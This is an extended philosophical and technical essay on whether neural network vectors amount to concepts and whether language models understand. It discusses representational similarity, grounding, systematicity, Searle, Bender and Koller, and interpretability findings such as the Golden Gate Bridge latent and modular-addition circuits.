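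Laakso and Cottrell tried this on small networks trained to label 627 colour samples as red, yellow, green, blue or purple from measurements of their light. Each network received the measurements in one of four codes, as if different species had different eyes. Networks with the same code had distance correlations above 0.87. Between networks with different codes, the correlations were above 0.8 for three of the codes and somewhat lower when the fourth was involved.

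Those three codes were already correlated with one another before training, two of them almost perfectly, so the result is less striking than it looks. The fourth code, which numbered the samples, is more interesting because it was almost uncorrelated with the rest. However, the samples were in order of colour, so their numbers already contained much of the colour information.

All the networks also learned the same five labels. A network that puts each colour in its own tight cluster has small distances within colours and large ones between them. Any two such networks will have highly correlated distances, however differently they arrange the shades within each cluster.

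The method shows that spaces can be compared without matching dimensions, but not that matching distances are enough for a shared concept. The twelve months and the twelve hours on a clock face can form identical circles. If we pair January with one o'clock, February with two o'clock and so on, the correlation between their distances is 1, even though months and hours are different concepts. Laakso and Cottrell avoid such mismatches by pairing vectors that come from the same input, so the inputs, which lie outside the space, help determine what the vectors represent. Whether a concept's content depends on its role in a larger system is a separate philosophical dispute.

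### Convergence and translation

Modern networks differ from each other far more than the colour networks did, since some train on text and others on images. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) summarizes it as the claim that increasingly capable models tend towards a shared statistical representation of reality, even with different training goals and kinds of data. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues for a similar shared structure and includes Du and colleagues' odd-one-out results among its evidence.

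Gröger, Wen and Brbić dispute the strongest version of the convergence claim. Pierucci and colleagues report that when the three corrected similarity scores for the effect of model size, the evidence for overall convergence became much weaker, but agreement about which items are neighbours persisted. Two networks might both place "robin" near "sparrow" and "hammer" near "saw", but differ in how far they place birds from tools. Shared neighbours would support the idea that networks form similar small groups, but would give little support to a single common map.

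If two spaces arranged the same concepts in the same way, we could in principle translate between them without a dictionary, by finding the matching that preserves the distances. This would fail if the spaces contained only the twelve months, evenly spaced in a circle. The circle can be rotated into twelve positions and also flipped, so 24 matchings preserve every distance, only one of which is correct. Adding words such as "ski" and "beach" breaks the symmetry, because they are closer to some months than to others. In a large vocabulary, there may be only one good matching. Successful translation without a dictionary would be stronger evidence of shared structure than a correlation over pairs that the researcher matched in advance.

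Even perfect convergence would not show that the shared features are human concepts. Pierucci and colleagues point out that two networks could arrive at the same distinction without people having an adequate concept for it. They also note that most methods start with a human category and search for it in the network, so they readily find features that match human categories but tend to miss others. They acknowledge that it is an open empirical question whether trained models use distinctions that people can't express.

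### Agreement that comes from the data

Two networks can agree because they learned from the same statistics. Suppose that each learns word vectors whose dot products equal the entries of one table M, which records how strongly words associate in text. The squared distance between the vectors for words i and j is then

‖vᵢ − vⱼ‖² = Mᵢᵢ + Mⱼⱼ − 2Mᵢⱼ

The right-hand side doesn't depend on either network, so the two will have exactly the same distances and pass Laakso and Cottrell's test with a correlation of 1, even if one uses the vectors to forecast the weather and the other never uses them. Real networks only approximate such a table, but the circles of months and trees of animals in earlier sections came from word counts in much the same way.

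The same explanation covers some of the agreement with people, because people wrote the text. GloVe vectors, made from word counts alone, matched human ratings of size and danger and grouped objects into human categories about as well as large language models. So a system can match human judgements well without reasoning with the concepts.

Images and text share statistics because both reflect the same world, where cups often stand on tables. Two networks can also produce similar distances while responding to different properties. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every car on a road, a network that responds to the objects' shapes and one that responds to the backgrounds will produce much the same distances. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that comparing distances has led researchers to wrong conclusions about mechanisms, particularly when they compare networks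 with the primate visual system.

None of this rules out shared concepts. People also learn from word statistics. Grand and colleagues cite evidence that people blind from birth know which colours are similar, knowledge they may have gained from language. Two people who learned about whales from the same book can share the concept "whale". But agreement on typical cases is weak evidence of shared concepts, because a common source makes such agreement easy to get.

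Cases in which the simple statistics give the wrong answer are more useful. A photograph of a cow on a beach would distinguish the two image networks. Lepori and colleagues' sentence about the microscope is a similar test for language, because the word "microscope" fits the topic but a microscope can't fund research. A demanding test for two networks would be to translate a concept direction from one into the other and check whether adding it changes the second network's behaviour in the same way, including on inputs where the usual associations fail.

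## When a vector counts as a concept

Agreement with human judgements shows that a vector correlates with something people have a concept of, but correlation alone does not make the vector a concept. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the examples of smoke, which carries information about fire, and a thermometer, which carries information about temperature. Neither has a concept of anything. Philosophers therefore require more than correlation for an internal state to *represent* something. Many also hold that a representation is a concept only if it can combine with other representations in thought.

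### Information, use and error

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) takes three conditions that many philosophers of cognitive science accept and turns each into an experiment. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the network uses this information for its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property.

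To establish *information*, a probe that succeeds on new vectors is enough. The underlying quantity is mutual information, the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

H(X) is the uncertainty about X in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Suppose 50 of 100 passages mention a certain bridge, and a latent is active on 45 of those and on 5 of the others. Knowing whether the latent is active reduces the uncertainty about whether a passage mentions the bridge from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the latent carries 0.53 bits.

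Showing *use* requires editing the vector so that the property is harder to read from it, as amnesic probing does. Harding adds that probes for other properties should give nearly the same predictions as before, and that the network's output should get worse in a way that fits the property. Suppose a model gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% after "the man with the children". If the edit changes this to 50% each, the model was using grammatical number. If the edit instead produces 99% "was" and 1% "were", it has probably damaged something other than number.

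The test for *error* starts with a mistake the model makes. Suppose it rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, perhaps because its vector for "waltzes" records the word as a verb. The researcher changes the vector until probes classify the word as a noun. If the model then rates the sentence as more acceptable, the original vector misrepresented the word. A definition based on information alone may not allow for such errors. According to the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that there is a fire only if there is one, so a state can't carry false information.

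Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, keeps versions of the first two conditions but drops the third. The system must be able to exploit the information, and the state must help cause robust behaviour, which is behaviour that survives small changes in circumstances. Yetman rejects the error condition because a representation can be accurate without being used successfully, and vice versa. A map of Toronto that gets only the highways right is good enough for a driver who stays on the highways, while a driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round can get lost.

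These examples show that error and failure differ. They are less convincing against the condition itself, because calling the first map mostly wrong already requires a standard for what it should show. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) also omits the condition, but only because it is redundant for the paper's purpose of identifying beliefs.

*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) examines a different kind of representation, in which relations among internal states mirror relations among things, as distances on a map mirror distances in a city. Such mirroring is easy to find, since even distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires that later processing respond to the internal relations,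 and that the system succeed at its task because those relations match the relations among the things represented.

As an example of the first requirement, Williams cites an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick. To name the capital of Poland, a language model added a vector in some of its layers, which changed its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". The researchers then added the same vector while the model processed other countries, which changed "China" to "Beijing" and "Somalia" to "Mogadishu". However, 37% of the interventions had no effect.

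### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) apply such conditions to the Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet. The latent clearly passes the information test, because its strongest activations occur almost exclusively on references to the bridge, but the other two tests are harder.

Beckmann and Queloz take the steering experiment, in which Claude described itself as the bridge, as evidence that the model uses the latent. It is good evidence for the causal role Yetman requires. To meet Harding's test, though, a researcher would have to remove the latent's information and check that the model gets worse at naming the orange bridge in San Francisco while still answering questions about other bridges. Steering made the answers worse, so it can't show that the latent helps the model answer ordinary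 questions.

The latent for errors in code comes closer to meeting Harding's condition, because lowering it made the model predict the output the corrected program would have given. On Williams's account, a single latent is the wrong thing to test, because it has no internal relations that could mirror anything. A suitable test would use several landmarks and check whether the distances between their vectors help the model identify which landmarks are close together.

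As an example of error, Beckmann and Queloz cite Claude's misapplication of "Golden Gate Bridge" to itself, but researchers forced that mistake from outside. The latent's weak activations on other bridges are more natural candidates, but whether they are errors depends on the latent's function. A weak response to the Brooklyn Bridge is a small mistake if the latent's function is to signal the Golden Gate Bridge, but correct if its function is to signal how closely a text resembles talk of the Golden Gate Bridge.

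The activations don't determine which job the latent has. Beckmann and Queloz mention that a standard could instead come from other people's assessments of the model's output or from a function that the latent acquired in training. The latent passes the error test only if one of these provides a standard. Harding's version of the test would also require a real mistake to correct, such as a text about a similar red bridge in Lisbon that activates the latent and makes the model write about San Francisco.

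### Red squares and blue circles

A state could meet all three conditions and still not be a concept. English speakers hear "r" and "l" as different sounds, but this doesn't require the ability to think about those sounds. Concepts can be recombined. Someone who can think that the cup is red and that the ball is heavy can also think that the ball is red.

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn based their 1988 attack on neural networks, *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, on the observation that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. They called this *systematicity* and explained it by proposing that thoughts, like sentences, have parts that combine by rule, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged. Networks of associated units have no such parts, they argued, so nothing guarantees that a network capable of one thought is capable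 of the other. They added that a network with such parts and rules would only be a new way to implement a symbolic mind.

Adding vectors illustrates the *binding problem*, in which a representation shows which properties are present but not which belong together. Let red be (1, 2), blue (3, 1), square (0.6, 0.8) and circle (0.8, −0.6). The vectors for "red square, blue circle" add up to (5.4, 3.2), and so do those for "blue square, red circle".

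The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky's solution was to multiply before adding. The *tensor product* of two vectors, written ⊗, lists every product of an entry of the first with an entry of the second:

red ⊗ square = (1 × 0.6, 1 × 0.8, 2 × 0.6, 2 × 0.8) = (0.6, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6)

blue ⊗ circle = (2.4, −1.8, 0.8, −0.6)

These sum to (3, −1, 2, 1). To find the square's colour, we take the dot product of the square vector with the first two numbers, and then with the last two. This gives 3 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 1 and 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, and (1, 2) is red. This works because the two shape vectors are perpendicular and have length 1.

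| Scene | Plain sum | Sum of tensor products | Colour of the square | Colour of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (5.4, 3.2) | (3, −1, 2, 1) | (1, 2), red | (3, 1), blue |
| Blue square, red circle | (5.4, 3.2) | (2.6, 1.8, 2.2, −0.4) | (3, 1), blue | (1, 2), red |

For a sentence about John and Mary, the roles of lover and loved replace the shapes, and the two people replace the colours. The drawback is that tensor products are large. The product of two vectors with 1,000 entries each has a million entries.

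Fodor and Brian McLaughlin rejected this solution in 1990. The word "red" is part of the written phrase "red square" and can affect a reader, but no part of (3, −1, 2, 1) is the vector for red. We can calculate that vector from the four numbers, but they are also the sum of (3, 2) ⊗ (1, 0) and (−1, 1) ⊗ (0, 1), which contains neither red nor blue. Fodor and McLaughlin concluded that the supposed parts aren't present and so can't cause anything. They also objected that tensor products don't guarantee systematicity, since an engineer could just as well build a network that can represent John loving Mary but not Mary loving John.

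Experiments on recurrent networks help answer the first objection. The subspaces that Csordás and colleagues swapped in large GRUs are close to a tensor product with positions as roles. Swapping one of these subspaces changed the output as expected, which makes it a cause in any ordinary sense. But the small GRUs did not have such subspaces. Whether a network has separable parts therefore depends on its size and training, so Fodor and McLaughlin's second objection still stands.

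Language models also provide some evidence of shared parts. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. The edited model also wrote that a walk to the tower passes the Brandenburg Gate. Budding argues that language models can have *tacit knowledge*, meaning rules that are not written down anywhere in the system but correspond to something that causes its behaviour.

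### Similarity, definitions, relations and theories

In *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*, Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue that vectors can have the structure Fodor and Pylyshyn demanded, along with many other properties psychologists have found in human concepts. Distances between vectors can represent similarity and typicality, with "robin" closer to "bird" than "penguin" is. Differences between vectors can represent some relations, such as singular and plural, and binding can represent others.

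Words and whole phrases can have positions in the same vector space, which makes definitions possible. Researchers have trained models to produce a definition from a word's vector and to find a vector that fits a given definition. Even a category someone has just made up, such as presents for a friend who has published a book, can have a vector. In informal trials, language models suggested a personalized pen and literary-themed jewelry for such a friend.

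Theories are harder, because a concept like "electron" gets much of its meaning from its connections with "charge", "nucleus" and so on. Piantadosi and colleagues explain this with *Church encoding*, named after the logician Alonzo Church, which uses the operations of one system to imitate those of another. A computer that can handle only whole numbers can store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b), and add fractions by the rule

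(a, b) + (c, d) = (ad + cb, bd)

Written as pairs of numbers, ½ + ⅓ is (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (1 × 3 + 1 × 2, 2 × 3) = (5, 6), or 5/6. The first number in a pair is the numerator only because of how the rules use it. Piantadosi and colleagues propose that a concept's vector likewise gets its meaning from its role in the computation, a view called conceptual role semantics.

They also describe *vector symbolic architectures*, which multiply vectors entry by entry, so the result doesn't grow as a tensor product does. If Virginia is (1, 1, −1, −1) and George Washington is (1, −1, 1, −1), the product (1, −1, −1, 1) can record that Washington was born in Virginia. Dividing this product by Washington's vector gives Virginia's vector. With long random vectors, we can add many such facts together and still recover each one approximately.

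Random vectors work well because they are nearly perpendicular, but representing similarity requires related concepts to have similar vectors. Suppose robin and sparrow have length 1 and a cosine of 0.8, and tensor products bind "nest" to robin and "barn" to sparrow. If we then ask where the robin is, we get nest + 0.8 × barn. Piantadosi and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and suggest that each mental task may use a different projection of a shared vector, but how to combine these methods is an open problem.

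Their argument better supports claims about what vectors can represent than claims about what human concepts are. They acknowledge that Church encoding lets even grids of cells that switch on and off by simple rules carry out any computation, so this ability is no reason to prefer vectors. The stronger reason is that vectors can combine such structure with degrees of similarity. The argument doesn't show that trained networks do this, and Shani and colleagues found that in most language models, how close a bird's name is to the word "bird" has little to do with how typical a bird it is.

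### What connects a vector to the world

A vector's role in a computation may not be enough to determine what it is about, since different sets of concepts can have the same internal relations, like the months and the clock hours in the earlier example. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad illustrated the problem with a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Someone who knows no language can look up a word but will find only more unfamiliar symbols.

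In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that an analogous problem arises for networks that compute with vectors. The *vector grounding problem* is to explain how a vector inside a network can refer to something in the world without depending on a person's interpretation. They call this connection between vector and world *referential grounding* and distinguish it from other senses of "grounding", such as links between words or a shared understanding between speakers.

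Their solution has two conditions. The state must carry information about something in the world, even if only indirectly, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because that information was useful. Training on text can meet the first condition, since the people who wrote the text live in the world. Fine-tuning can meet the second. If trainers reward accurate answers, training keeps some internal states because they track the facts that make the answers accurate. Tracking those facts is then the states' function, which would also provide the standard needed to say when the Golden Gate Bridge latent is wrong.

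Coelho Mollo and Millière are more cautious about training on text prediction alone, but think it may be enough in domains with strict rules, such as board games. They also argue that cameras and robot bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

Williams similarly argues that fine-tuning on human feedback can make a model's task to give true answers rather than to predict what people write. Suppose that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but most people haven't heard and still write "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is then the right answer if the model's task is to predict what people write, but the wrong one if its task is to give true answers.

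The example also shows a weakness in the argument. Raters who haven't heard the news will keep rewarding "Warsaw", so training selects for what raters believe, which is usually but not always true. A defender could reply that selection often works through imperfect signs. Frogs evolved to snap at small black flying things because those things were usually flies, so the function of snapping is still to catch flies.

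Indirect information can also be unreliable. Williams points out that people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or long gone, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

Even a model that answers truthfully might rely only on patterns in text. In an experiment that Williams discusses, Chen and colleagues moved the vectors for city names away from those that a probe associated with the cities' true coordinates. The models then got worse at naming the country each city is in. This could be because the models use the encoded locations, but the edit might also have disrupted associations between words, and the researchers didn't compare the two explanations.

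Williams proposes testing whether a model performs better when its vectors follow facts or common word pairings. For example, text may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital. A researcher could move the model's vectors towards the pattern of true capitals in one run and towards the pattern of common word pairs in another, then compare how much each change improves performance. Better performance would mean more accurate predictions for a model trained only to predict text, and more true answers for one trained to be truthful.

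Other critics doubt how much the proposed solution achieves. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but says the problem is still unsolved. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what such grounding is good for if it isn't evidence of understanding. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, a reader objects that engineers also tune simple feedback controllers, such as those that keep a machine's temperature steady, until their internal states guide them successfully. It seems most consistent to accept that such controllers represent temperature in this minimal sense, but then grounding alone can't make a vector a concept. Coelho Mollo and Millière also allow that a model's states might refer to features of the world that match no human concept.

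In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026), Rhee criticizes the idea that reference is a link between one word and one thing. We can't observe such a link in other people. We judge that they are talking about Paris because they can connect it with the Louvre, distinguish it from Paris, Texas, and accept correction if they call it the capital of Germany. Rhee calls this organized set of abilities a *referential profile*. Human profiles also draw on perception and memory, which language models lack. But text preserves traces of these profiles, and training can turn those traces into patterns of weights and activations. This gives a model at most a derivative form of reference.

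On this view, a latent that responds to the word "Paris" could be only a small part of how a model refers to the city. Researchers would also have to test whether the model distinguishes the two cities across many contexts and draws the right conclusions about each. Yet a model could do much of this by learning how people write about Paris. Rhee would reply that those patterns of writing already reflect people's dealings with the city. That explains how the patterns could carry information about Paris, but not whether the model succeeds because its vectors match the city or because they match the text. Williams's test would measure which of the two it is.

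## Whether concept vectors amount to understanding

A network could have vectors for "mass", "height" and "fall" that meet every condition for representation and still be unable to calculate how far a stone falls in two seconds. Understanding usually means more than having the relevant concepts. People disagree about how much more, and many arguments over whether language models understand are partly about what "understand" means.

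In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) try to separate the two. They phrase each question as "Does S understand T?", where S is a system and T is the thing to be understood, and then ask what understanding is supposed to consist of.

### Looking up and working out

Their example is a pair of imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of measured distances and returns the entry for the time it receives. EQUATION computes

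d = ½gt²

On one test, LOOK-UP gives the right answer 83% of the time and EQUATION only 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance. With g = 9.8, EQUATION predicts a fall of 19.6 metres in two seconds and 30.6 in two and a half. LOOK-UP can't give an answer for two and a half seconds unless someone has measured that fall.

On a *model-based* account, understanding is a matter of what a system contains. EQUATION then understands falling better, because it contains the relation between distance and time, while LOOK-UP contains only separate pairs of numbers. On an *ability-based* account, understanding is a matter of what a system can do. LOOK-UP then understands falling better if only the test score matters, but EQUATION does if the ability has to extend to new times.

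The two accounts can therefore give the same verdict on EQUATION for different reasons. On the model-based account, the understanding consists in having the formula, and the correct answers are evidence of it, whereas on the other account it consists in the ability itself, which the formula only explains. Concept vectors matter directly only on the model-based account, which also needs a criterion for which internal states count. Chen and colleagues add that the system must use those states. We would hesitate to say that someone who keeps misapplying Newton's law of gravitation understands it, even if a scan showed the law encoded in their brain.

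Either account can also require a particular history or experience. Suppose an AI therapist has talked for months with a patient called Alex, and would be in exactly the same internal state if it had talked instead to a very similar person, Alex B. Anyone who thinks it understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on its history, since its internal state would be the same either way. Experience matters in a different example, where a mother tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter hasn't experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly.

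### The Chinese room

John Searle's 1980 thought experiment is the best-known argument that correct answers aren't enough for understanding. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room, receives messages in Chinese and follows a book of instructions to find suitable replies. To people outside, the person seems to understand Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program, which is all the person does, can't amount to understanding.

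The example is a strong objection to a purely ability-based account. Whether it also works against a model-based one seems to depend on what is in the book. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that finds every reply in a table, much like LOOK-UP. But with a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰ strings of twenty words, roughly as many as there are atoms in the observable universe, so no real book could list a reply to each. A usable book would need instructions that also work for messages its author never thought of, and following them might involve keeping notes on who did what in a story. On a model-based account, those notes could be grounds for saying that the room as a whole has some understanding.

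This is close to the standard reply to Searle, that the person is only one part of a system and the system understands Chinese. In Chen's terms, the reply changes S. Searle answered that the person could memorize the whole book and still not understand a word of Chinese.

For Searle, it makes no difference how sophisticated the instructions are, so no discovery about a network's vectors could count for or against his argument. Chen and colleagues suggest that the argument appeals to people partly because reading Chinese is presumably a different experience for a Chinese speaker than for the person following the instructions. On that reading, the example supports the view that understanding requires experience, but it doesn't refute either account of what else understanding takes.

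### The octopus and the coconut

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave a more specific argument about language models in 2020, which Piantadosi and Hill (2022) retell in *Meaning without reference in large language models* before arguing against it. In this thought experiment, an octopus learns to use words correctly by eavesdropping on two people on land, without ever encountering the things they talk about. Its ability to use the word "coconut" doesn't help it pick out a coconut.

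Bender and Koller's argument rests on two definitions, which Rhee summarizes. *Form* is any observable realization of language, such as marks on paper or bytes. *Meaning* is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what the speaker intends to communicate. A system trained on form alone receives only one side of this relation, so they conclude that it can't learn meaning.

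This argument is about what a model received in training, and it is narrower than Searle's. It doesn't apply in the same way to models that also train on images. Its weak step is the inference that a model can't learn what it never receives. Piantadosi and Hill point out that we can work out a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's position. The measurements don't contain gravity, but gravity produced the movements they record. In the same way, people's concepts produced the text. Piantadosi and Hill also mention AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It was never given a zinc ion in training, yet it often correctly arranges the parts of a protein around the place where one belongs.

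How much a model can learn about coconuts from text is therefore an empirical question, and the evidence so far is mixed. Du and colleagues' two models sorted objects much as people do but lacked the human dimensions for white, red and black. Models may learn more from text about what people do with coconuts than about what coconuts look like.

Rhee attributes another reply to Mandelkern and Linzen, who accept the demand about history and argue that language models meet it. They hold that the strings in a model's training data are more than bare strings because people have used them to refer to things. We can refer to Napoleon through such a chain of uses even though none of us has met him. But the chain secures little beyond reference. Someone who has overheard the name "Napoleon" once can refer to him by asking who he was, while understanding almost nothing about him.

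### Meaning from conceptual roles

Piantadosi and Hill doubt that reference is the main part of meaning. A postage stamp could be made of glass, too small to see, or larger than a house, and intelligent ants might use scented ones. Nobody has considered all these possible stamps, so familiarity with stamps can't determine the concept. Something is a stamp, roughly, because you pay for it and attach it to a letter so that the letter gets delivered. When credit cards became a form of payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

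Similarly, the equation f = ma relates force, mass and acceleration without specifying what any of them ultimately is. Most people who use it couldn't say either, but their thoughts about force aren't meaningless. On this view, a form of conceptual role semantics, the octopus has much of the meaning of "coconut" but not all of it, much like people who used the word "water" without knowing that water is H₂O.

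This puts Piantadosi and Hill on the model-based side. They hold that we can tell what a model means only from how its internal states relate to one another, not from its architecture or training data. That seems a better starting point than deciding the matter in advance from the training data, but it leaves two difficulties.

Relations between vectors may not determine what a concept is about, since the vectors for months and for clock hours can form the same circle. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as an optional part of a concept's role, but this view is more plausible for "justice" than for "coconut".

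The second difficulty is with the evidence they cite. Models' vectors match human judgements of similarity, but so do vectors made from word counts. A word's role also involves more than similarity. A stamp goes on a letter and not the reverse, but the cosine between the vectors for "stamp" and "letter" is the same in both directions. They also cite models' success at tasks such as answering questions and continuing stories. This is more relevant, because a system that has captured the role of "stamp" should draw the right conclusions about stamps in cases it hasn't met.

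### Hinton's interacting features

Geoffrey Hinton has argued in lectures that understanding, in people as well as machines, consists of turning words into features and letting those features interact to predict the next word.

Hinton's favourite illustration is a tiny network from 1985 that learned about family trees. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, he explains that it trained on triples such as "Mary has mother Victoria", predicting the third item from the first two. After training, the vectors for individual people had features people could interpret, such as nationality and generation. If Mary is English and in the third generation of her family, these features combine with "has mother" to predict someone English, female and from the second generation. The same interactions between features work for everyone else's mother, so the network doesn't have to store each fact separately.

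According to the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* page, Hinton used this network in June 2025 to show how two theories of meaning fit together. One theory defines a word's meaning by its relations to other words, and the other by a set of features. The network learns features whose interactions reproduce the relations. In WNYC Studios' *How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he contrasts this with older AI programs that applied rules to stored facts. He says of the brain that "we don't store symbolic expressions", and describes large, interacting patterns of activity, which he calls vectors. According to a listener's notes on another lecture, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*, the same idea applies to language models, which generate every sentence instead of retrieving it.

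Even Hinton would not count concept vectors alone as understanding, because in his view understanding depends on how features interact. Word2vec also learns features, but it uses them only to compute dot products.

Hinton's account doesn't distinguish good interactions between features from bad ones. A network could turn words into features, combine them badly and get most things wrong, and still be doing what he describes. To say that it understands less, we need a standard from outside the account, such as the network's performance or its fit with the facts. His claim about people is also a hypothesis about the brain, and similar judgements from people and models support it only weakly.

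### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz offer a more detailed standard. They take understanding to be a matter of seeing connections and divide it into three tiers:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects the different appearances of one thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge latent does for text in several languages and pictures.
- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects concepts into facts, such as the fact that the bridge is in San Francisco. It also covers facts that change, such as the state of an Othello board.
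- *Principled understanding* connects many facts through one rule.

Concept vectors supply only the first tier. Even refined ones, such as Lepori and colleagues' vectors for improbable and impossible events, classify cases without explaining them. For the second tier, a network needs weights that lead from one concept to another. For example, a transformer layer can map the direction for the bridge to a vector with a large component along the direction for San Francisco.

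The clearest example of the third tier is an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around like hours on a clock. In this arithmetic 55 + 71 = 13, because 126 − 113 = 13. The network soon got every training example right but did poorly on new sums, so it had evidently memorized the examples. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100%.

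The researchers found that the network now placed each number on a circle and added angles. It gives each candidate answer c a score of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where k is how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The score is highest when c is the right answer. With k = 1 the neighbouring numbers score almost as well, so the network adds up the scores from five circles with different values of k. Two circles are enough to show why this helps. The values of k below are made up.

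| Candidate for 55 + 71 | Score, k = 1 | Score, k = 30 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | −0.10 | 0.90 |
| 28 | 0.67 | 0.99 | 1.67 |

The numbers 13 and 14 lie at almost the same point on the first circle, and 13 and 28 lie at almost the same point on the second, but the two positions together identify 13. A circle of weekdays makes this rotation possible, but Llama may not use it.

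In Chen's terms, the network began as LOOK-UP and turned into EQUATION, and for a while it contained both. Nanda and colleagues switched off each part in turn to measure how well the other did alone. The training penalty on large weights eventually removed the memorized answers.

On a model-based account, this is about the best evidence there is. But a pocket calculator also follows a general rule for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could answer that the network discovered its rule from examples, whereas an engineer built the calculator's rule in. That answer depends on how the network acquired its rule, so their third tier may require more than the right mechanism. They could also accept that the calculator has a very narrow kind of understanding, which would be consistent but would make "understanding" a less interesting term.

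Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, looked for general rules in the reasoning of much larger models. They wrote arguments with the same logical structure about different topics and in different languages, and recorded the model's vector yₜ after each step t. The vectors grouped mainly by topic, but the changes from one step to the next, yₜ − yₜ₋₁, were more alike for arguments with the same logic, even when the topics were unrelated. Shuffling the steps removed this similarity but not the grouping by topic.

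This finding has been presented as evidence against the view that language models are "stochastic parrots", which recombine phrases without understanding them. It does show that the vectors record more than the topic. But matching steps may also share words such as "if" and "therefore", and similarity between vectors doesn't show whether the model uses the logic to reach its conclusions.

### Correct definitions, wrong examples

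When a person defines a haiku correctly, we assume they can also recognize one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named after villages with elaborate fronts and nothing behind them, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this assumption fails for language models. Someone who wrongly believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake consistently, so a few well-chosen questions can expose it. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a *keystone*. A person must understand the concept to answer all of them correctly. If models misunderstand concepts in ways that people don't, they can answer every question correctly without understanding the concept.

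"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to classify examples, write their own and edit existing ones. The table shows how often some of the models failed at these tasks with concepts they had defined correctly. The last column comes from a separate test, in which a model wrote an example or a counterexample and later had to say which it was. The paper doubles the rates in the first and last columns so that guessing scores 1, and the table gives the rates before doubling.

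| Model | Wrong when classifying | Wrong when writing | Wrong when editing | Disagreed with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.5% | 38% | 35% | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24.5% | 23% | 29% | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.5% | 39% | 52% | 2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% | 6.5% |

These failures matter on almost any account of understanding. On the ability view, defining a concept is a small part of understanding it. According to conceptual role semantics, a model that can define a slant rhyme but can't recognize one has only part of the concept's role.

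Mancoridis and colleagues also conclude that the models contain conflicting representations of the same idea. That conclusion fits GPT-4o, which often rejected its own examples, much better than DeepSeek-R1, which rarely did but still got half its edits wrong. They studied only the models' answers, and a model might have a single good vector for slant rhyme but still fail because it receives words as pieces of text and can't easily tell how they sound.

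The size of the problem is also uncertain. In a second, automatic test, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. o3-mini was inconsistent 33% of the time on this test and 1.5% on the test in the table, so the result depends heavily on the procedure. To show that the tasks weren't simply too hard, the researchers gave examples of mistakes that people wouldn't make, which is weaker evidence than human scores on the same questions. People who can define the sunk cost fallacy, for example, sometimes commit it. The newest models in the study were o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, so the figures are a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

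### One skull, two networks

The opposite case is a system whose answers are all correct but whose internal representations are disorganized. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same picture of a skull. Each receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by choosing the ones they liked and letting the program vary them. The second had the same layout of units but started from random weights, and it learned through ordinary training to copy the first network's picture almost perfectly.

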